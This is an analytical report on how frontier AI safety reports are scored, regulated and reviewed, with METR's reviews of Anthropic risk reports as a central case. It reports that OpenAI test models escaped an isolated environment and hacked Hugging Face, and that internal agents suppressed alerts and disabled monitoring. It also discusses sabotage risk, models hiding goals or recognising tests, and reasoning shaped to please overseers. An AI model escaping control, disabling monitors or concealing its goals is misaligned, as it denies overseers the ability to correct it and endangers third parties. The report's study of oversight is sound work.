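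Nobody appears to have published similar scores for 2026 reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the much longer cards of 2026 are consistent with that. But at least one of the gaps has lasted, since Mowshowitz asked in November 2026 what would have changed Anthropic's mind on CB-2.

### How much two raters can disagree

Even with STREAM's detailed instructions, Reed and colleagues found that scoring took some subjective judgment, and they expect reasonable people to dispute some of their marks. They don't report in the main text how often the two analysts disagreed before the group discussion. That rate would help readers judge whether another team would reach the same scores.

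An invented example shows why a simple percentage isn't enough. Suppose two raters check the report on Heron against 28 criteria and mark each one as met or not met. Each rater marks 14 as met. They agree on 20 criteria, marking 10 as met and 10 as not met. They disagree on the other eight, four in each direction.

The raters agree on 20 of 28 criteria, or 71%. But they would have agreed on many of them by luck. If each had tossed a coin for every criterion, both would have said "met" a quarter of the time and "not met" another quarter, for an agreement of 50%. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

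kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters' kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. A kappa of 0 means that raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they agreed on everything, so these two were a little less than halfway between chance and full agreement.

Both raters would still publish the same total, 14 out of 28, so anyone who compared only the totals would think they agreed perfectly. Heron's developer, trying to find out what to add to its report, would receive two lists of 14 missing items with only 10 in common.

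The problem can get worse as reports improve. Suppose the developer writes a more thorough report, and each rater now marks 24 criteria as met and four as missing, but no criterion is marked missing by both. They still agree on 20 of the 28 criteria, or 71%. Because both say "met" so often, chance alone would produce an agreement of (24/28)² + (4/28)², or about 76%. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or −0.17 with unrounded figures.

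STREAM has a middle category, partially satisfied, so some scoring disagreements are more serious than others. A weighted kappa can account for this by counting a disagreement between satisfied and not satisfied more heavily than one between satisfied and partially satisfied. Two reviewers reached high agreement on a related task in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). They sorted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation into categories, and their kappa was between 0.87 and 0.90 for questions with a single answer. But deciding what kind of advice a sentence contains may be easier than deciding whether a developer has described its elicitation "in sufficient detail".

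Group discussion, as Reed and colleagues used it, probably makes the final scores more accurate, because someone who missed a footnote can be shown it. But it doesn't show how reliable the scoring is, since three people can reach a consensus by deferring to the most confident one. This matters little for a research paper. If a regulator or customer made decisions based on STREAM scores, developers would have good reason to ask first for the kappa, a measure of how much scorers agree beyond chance.

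### Scores that cover more than three reports

Other projects score many more documents than Reed and colleagues did, but each counts something different, and their numbers are easy to misread.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated how well 412 individual claims about safety, evaluation and alignment were supported, using a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standard tests on many models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no support. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support.

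This measure comes closer to reasoning quality than a checklist does, because it concerns the link between a claim and its evidence. But a model card on Hugging Face can be a single page that one person wrote in an evening, so the figures are weak evidence about the 200-page reports of the leading companies. The 95% interval around the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, may also be too narrow. Its width is about what 412 independent claims would give, but the claims came from 92 documents, and an author who fails to support one claim will often fail to support the next.

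Reuel and colleagues built a monitoring tool that automatically collects published test results. When they described it in June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. The tool flags missing information, such as the settings needed to rerun a test, but doesn't give grades. For ordinary tests it checks for only two settings, the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers had supplied none.

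The tool also checks each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. This partly reflects gaps in the tool's database, though Reuel and colleagues treat it as a measure of public reporting. Many of the fields come from an automatically generated description of the benchmark, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no description loaded yet, whatever its creators had published. Similarly, developers may have reported the missing settings in PDFs that the tool doesn't read.

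Their finding that few results are independently checked is harder to dismiss. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error and two equally good models can easily score five points apart on a 100-question test. But the rest must come from differences in how the organisations ran the tests, which a reader can't notice when there is only one source. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on tests of AI agents.

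The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, is one of two well-known indices that score companies rather than documents. It checks whether a company discloses each of 100 items about its training data, computing power, model and users. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed many of the items and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score does not show that a company handles dangerous abilities well, since IBM's models were far from the most capable and most of the 100 items have nothing to do with dangerous-capability tests.

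The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, bases its AI Safety Index on expert judgment instead. Its staff collect evidence on each company's testing, safety policy, governance and plans for very advanced AI, and a panel of experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, the best grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. A panel can judge the quality of a company's argument, which a count of disclosures can't do. However, the grade combines so many things that a company could improve it without writing a better safety report, or write a much better report and get the same grade.

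### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. All three apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of the demanding duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

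| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for safety policies and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

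California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else the developer did to follow its own safety policy. It must also include some routine facts, such as the release date and supported languages. A system card that contains all this is enough. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same requirements, as does Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

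None of the three laws mentions the number of questions in a test, the experts' scores, elicitation or margins of error. California encourages developers to follow industry best practice but doesn't require them to. A standard such as STREAM could still have some legal effect, because each developer's safety policy has to describe the developer's approach to national and international standards and to agreed industry best practices. But a developer could describe its approach to STREAM in one sentence and then ignore most of the criteria.

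In one version of the Heron case, the developer ran an excellent test but published only the claim that Heron did worse than experts on it and therefore poses no risk. That sentence summarises an assessment and its result, so it would largely meet the requirement. The developer would have more trouble with another clause, present in all three laws, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Heron's developer would have to show that its inference was reasonable as well as honest, and the inference was bad. This clause is the closest the state laws come to requiring good reasoning, but it may also lead lawyers to replace clear conclusions with vague ones, which are harder to prove false.

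Developers may redact published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. STREAM calls for an attestation in such cases, but the laws of California and New York don't require anyone outside the developer to review the redacted material.

#### Who can check a report

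Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. Developers also send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these reports or summaries under the state's public records law. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations or specific dangers to the attorney general, and they can sue a developer that retaliates. This may be the law's most useful check, because those employees can compare a report with what happened, which an official with only the report can't do.

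*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The text of the law clearly reflects this trust in companies but provides much less for verification, with no inspections, no audits and no power to test a model. The study concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which should help.

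An earlier draft of the California bill would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature dropped this requirement before passing the bill. New York instead created a new office in its Department of Financial Services. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, that office will be able to make its own rules, so it could eventually ask for more detail than the law does.

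Illinois is so far the only one of the three to require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it, with redactions, and send a copy to the state.

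The auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer was right about the risk. An ambitious auditor could still examine the argument in a safety report, because the law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the audit covers that rule, but a cautious one could check only that the report exists, contains the four summaries and is the responsibility of someone senior. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it has a reason to prefer a cautious one.

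### The European code of practice

The European Union asks for more reasoning. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

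A company that signs the code must send the Commission's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" when it puts a model on the market. The report can follow within a few weeks if the company has a good reason for the delay and sends an interim version. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made its decision. The code also calls for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

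These requirements overlap with two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, missing example questions and missing falsification conditions. The European requirement on falsification covers future changes that would make a safety argument out of date, whereas STREAM also covers which test results would have led to a different conclusion. A developer could satisfy the code by writing that its argument would fail if someone stole the model's weights, without saying what test score would have changed its conclusion.

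The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Outside experts therefore can't tell whether companies give the regulator better arguments than they publish. Secrecy lets a company be frank about a weakness without informing attackers or competitors, but the quality of the reasoning then depends on whether the office's officials have the time and knowledge to challenge it.

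Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. California's limit of $1 million per violation would be negligible for the same company, although fines for several violations could add up and the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

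### Promises in a developer's own policy

California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and can fine those that don't. Before these laws, a company that broke its own safety policy faced little more than criticism. A developer still writes its own policy and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

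This arrangement has a sensible purpose, since developers have a better idea than legislators of which tests will matter in two years. But it also makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. If Heron's developer promises that ten virologists will spend two weeks trying to plan an attack with each new model, it breaks its policy when only eight are available, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate expert testing". The requirement to describe how the company approaches each subject limits vagueness somewhat, and New York's version includes the words "in detail". The Carnegie study lists the level of detail in these policies among the choices that California still has to make.

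In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. Its policy called for special safeguards in such cases to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

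OpenAI made the promise and later interpreted it in the same document that was supposed to show it had kept the promise. That interpretation may well be what the company meant all along, but an outsider couldn't tell from those documents. Only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, could take the question to court, and no penalty appears to have followed.

### California's case against OpenAI

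The most serious legal action over a developer's safety claims so far relies on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. Around the end of that month, he served a subpoena with further questions about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

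Bonta sued on 16 November for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published both a technical report and an independent one. No court has yet tested the allegations.

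California may have sued under older laws because of SB 53's limits. On a plain reading, a model's attack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage is a "critical safety incident" only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

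The investigation also suggests how hard it is to verify a developer's account, even with a subpoena. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. This is one side's description in a lawsuit, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If it is roughly accurate, the state had learned little that wasn't already public, despite having legal powers and a specific incident to investigate.

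Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The Associated Press reports that he cited the company's October admission that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that its next report should admit less. But they would also have to consider that the state is accusing OpenAI of deception, and that this accusation is harder to make against a company that has described its problems accurately.

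## What good reasoning in a report is and how reviewers judge it

Most people who score or enforce safety reports check what a developer disclosed, or whether it kept its promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also judged whether a developer's arguments are sound. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports and published many of its objections claim by claim. These reviews are by one organization and cover one developer, but they show in unusual detail where the reasoning in such reports goes wrong.

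### The parts of an argument

The quality of reasoning is easier to judge when a reader breaks an argument into parts and checks each one.

| Part | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Claim | Does the developer say exactly which risk is low, and for which models? |
| Relevant evidence | Does the evidence bear on that claim, or only on something similar? |
| Inference | Does the developer explain why the evidence supports the claim? |
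| Rival explanations | Could something else have produced the same results? |
| Uncertainty | Do doubts about the evidence reappear in the conclusion? |
| Conditions for change | Which findings would have led to a different conclusion? |

Heron's developer inferred from a low score on a textbook quiz that its model was safe. This reasoning fails every check but the first. The claim is clear, but the quiz is poor evidence for it. The inference relies on the unstated and false assumption that a model which knows less than an expert can't help a beginner. Heron's refusals are an obvious alternative explanation for the score. The developer also reported a margin of error but expressed no uncertainty in its conclusion, and it never said what score would have worried it.

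Heron might still be harmless, since bad arguments sometimes have true conclusions. A careful developer with good evidence will also sometimes be wrong. In many fields this matters less because people eventually learn from results whose judgment to trust, but this is much harder with catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the developer is right and 99% likely if the critic is, so it is very weak evidence for either estimate. It would take about 77 such years for the evidence to favour the developer by two to one. Nobody can wait that long, so outsiders have to judge the argument.

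### METR's early reviews

METR rates the major claims in a risk report on three scales, which assess reporting, reasoning and truth separately. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and included everything it could easily have shared. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer's confidence is appropriate. The third scale records whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

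METR also sorts its objections into minor, significant and critical issues, but these ratings don't fully separate the quality of an argument from the truth of its conclusion. METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. If METR believes that conclusion on other grounds, it can rate even a very poor argument for it as no worse than "significant", so readers who look only for critical issues will miss some serious faults.

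The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed and found most of the reasoning clear, but it raised several objections that match parts of the table above. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely relevant, which seems right, since a gullible person can still be a capable engineer. METR also suggested that the model might have behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. It asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could overturn the conclusion.

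METR found the reasoning weaker in the next report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found the evidence generally clearly represented but the analysis weak in several places. For example, Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its safety assessment. METR thought the evidence didn't strongly support this, partly because other testing had found misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and rated itself "uncertain" about the claim. Anthropic also didn't say, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted against its view that the model had no dangerous goals.

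A tally of METR's ratings, including those from its May review of a different Anthropic report, shows how much the quality of a report's reasoning can differ from the quality of its reporting.

| Review | Claims rated | Significant problems with information | Significant problems with reasoning | Claims METR did not fully agree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2026 (revised report) | 15 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
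| May 2026 (expected revisions) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The rows aren't comparable enough to show a trend, because METR chose which claims to rate, the May review covered a different kind of risk, and three of the seven problems in March came from the same doubt about Anthropic's safety assessment. It is also harder to argue that a more capable model is safe, so reasoning of the same quality could earn lower marks. Still, in the two 2026 reviews, METR found no significant problem with the information behind any claim it rated, but it faulted the reasoning behind half of those claims.

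Those figures describe the reports after Anthropic had responded to criticism. In March, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues once Anthropic had revised its text. Both significant issues concerned reasoning. For instance, METR had wanted Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable predictions. METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, and 3 and 9 in the final version, some of them new. Review evidently led Anthropic to improve at least the written version of its arguments. METR (2026) therefore tells readers to prefer its review of the original February version, which shows what Anthropic wrote before anyone outside had corrected it.

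### A checklist that helped a reviewer

METR's "assurance checklist" works quite differently from STREAM. METR first used it in 2025 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5. An outside tester has to assume many things about a model that only its developer can know, so METR wrote its assumptions down and asked OpenAI to respond to them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This is METR's own impression, and METR doesn't quantify the increase in confidence.

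METR published the text of a similar checklist with its October 2025 review of Anthropic. It contained ten assumptions, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

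Anthropic's answers are still confidential, but METR describes one that turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a developer that rewards or penalises what a model writes while thinking may teach it to write what the developer wants to see. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

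This is a rare documented case of a checklist leading to a better-founded argument, in large part because of the follow-up question. Anthropic had already filled in the item, apparently in good faith, but the answer was doubtful. If nobody had read it closely, the checklist would have produced a reassuring and possibly false statement. METR read it closely because its own conclusion depended on the answer, but few items on a reporting checklist have a reader with that reason to check them.

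METR also arranged to interview staff who hadn't seen their employer's responses, to compare those responses with what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. The method is good, but a single interview can't rule out much.

### The May 2026 review, step by step

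Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on automated research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up dangerous fields of science, or the development of AI itself. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 and its weaker models was very low. Its argument, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) presents it, runs roughly as follows:

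1. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and none believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.
2. Opus 4.6 therefore can't fully automate AI research and isn't close to doing so.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early warning for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
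4. A model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.
5. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is therefore very low.

Anthropic relied on a survey because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. Asking the people who use a model every day is a sensible fallback, but the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance, so a set of such answers can't establish that the chance is very low.

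More respondents wouldn't have fixed this. METR counted the small sample as only a minor issue, which seems fair. If 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, we can be 95% confident that at least 83% of their colleagues would too. But even if every employee at Anthropic had ticked that box, the probability they had in mind could have been anything up to 50%.

The 16 didn't all give the same answer at first, either. METR had already noted in its March review, from Anthropic's system card, that three respondents called a replacement likely with better tools and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed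 up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only shift the result toward less risk.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even then. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true. But Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which counts a missing answer as a "no". In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. A more accurate summary would be that one person didn't answer directly and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. That is much less impressive than the "0 of 16" in Anthropic's sabotage report.

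The survey's presentation may also have nudged respondents. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model required the next level of safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR treated both as minor and was more worried about whether anyone can answer such questions accurately. In METR's own randomised trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and result is relevant because Anthropic's argument rested on what people believed.

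The later steps had gaps that no survey could fill. Anthropic asserted without an argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought this was probably true. Anthropic also assumed that only full automation matters. METR pointed out that AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while humans chose the direction.

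METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field. The lack of such reports is better evidence than years without a rare catastrophe would be, because many people would have tried to automate their work with the model and some would have boasted of success. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It would then have asked for much more information and might have graded some of the issues as critical. Its grade for the argument therefore depended partly on what else it knew about the model.

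In its review, METR criticised the summary in the sabotage report using the five inconvenient answers that Anthropic had disclosed in its system card. But METR learned about the missing answer and the wording of the questions only through private correspondence. If Anthropic had printed the question with its answer options, any reader could have seen that "<50%" doesn't mean "very low".

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, as in the survey. Those changes are easy and make the report more accurate. In its updated review, METR still objected to the answer options, the early-warning assumption and the focus on full automation. To answer those objections, Anthropic would have needed new evidence or a different argument. METR suggested a survey with neutral wording, more people and an option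 such as "<1% chance", along with direct measures such as how much Anthropic spends on various research inputs.

### The acceleration threshold

In May, METR raised the possibility of rapid progress without full automation, which soon became the main question. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for it, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

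In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems and that AI was significantly speeding up internal research, but that Anthropic didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting again in October. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This verdict resembled the one in May. At Anthropic's invitation, METR also carried out a much deeper investigation from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

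In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

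METR listed reasons to doubt its own figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR called this very weak evidence. METR treated surveys consistently. In May it distrusted a staff survey that pointed to low risk, and in November it distrusted one that pointed to high risk. A reviewer who only wanted to embarrass or please the company would have judged one survey more strictly than the other.

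METR's estimate doesn't flatly contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. AI would then be making its research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times faster. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives multipliers from about 1.2 to 2.1. The true figures would be somewhat higher, since AI was already helping in the earlier period. On this reading, it was plausible but far from certain that Anthropic had crossed the line.

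Others thought the case was clearer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, on her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR, which had read the public and private versions of the August report, found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

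Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its stock market listing, setting a price of $70 to $78 a share, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. In the filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

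METR's review may have influenced the declaration, but Anthropic had other reasons to act, so we can't conclude that the review forced it. The timing fits, and the review gave the public an independent estimate that used unreleased models, which outsiders could not have made. But Anthropic's own published estimates were already rising. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, on the day METR published, that the company would release its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose anything that investors might later say it hid.

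Anthropic's stated reason also differs from METR's finding, because METR measured past progress and Anthropic cited progress it expected. Anthropic's policy counts either kind, so the company could declare the threshold met without agreeing that its August judgment of current models had been wrong. That may be an honest account of its view. But if expected progress counted in August too, readers of the August report needed to know what Anthropic expected then, and what changed by November. METR deserves credit for publishing an estimate before the company announced its decision, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the decision would have been different without it.

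### What a reviewer can't see or publish

METR had deeper access for the November assessment than for any other in the series, but the public version is the hardest to check. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published. Under their agreement, METR could only say what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

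McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risk worse. Both reasons are plausible, but they support the same cuts, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its business.

Redactions had mattered much less in earlier reports. For the pilot report in 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text was material to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and clearly marked. The sabotage report for Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and METR thought one of them hid some information that Anthropic could have published with little harm. In both cases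 a reader could follow most of the argument without the missing text. In November, readers could not see most of the evidence and had to rely on METR's word, which is close to what STREAM calls an attestation.

During the March and May reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of METR's own documents. METR hopes to replace this with a right to remove sensitive details only. Anthropic does not appear to have abused the veto. METR reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and made no such changes in May. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the developer can block a harsh verdict may soften it in advance, and readers would not be able to tell from the published review.

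Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, and reviewers had to take it on trust. METR couldn't directly verify the estimates it received in 2025 of how much computing had gone into Opus 4. In May it received only summaries of the survey follow-ups. Mowshowitz found the 186-page August report more revealing than he had expected, but his praise in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. These reviews are good at finding mistakes when a developer answers questions honestly, but a developer that lied consistently would be much harder to catch.

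METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to keep inviting it back. Few other groups could replace it, because the work takes technical skill, months of staff time and a company's trust. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed both sabotage reports. Its members may know more than METR does, but they work for the company they are reviewing.

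### Whether people can rate reasoning reliably

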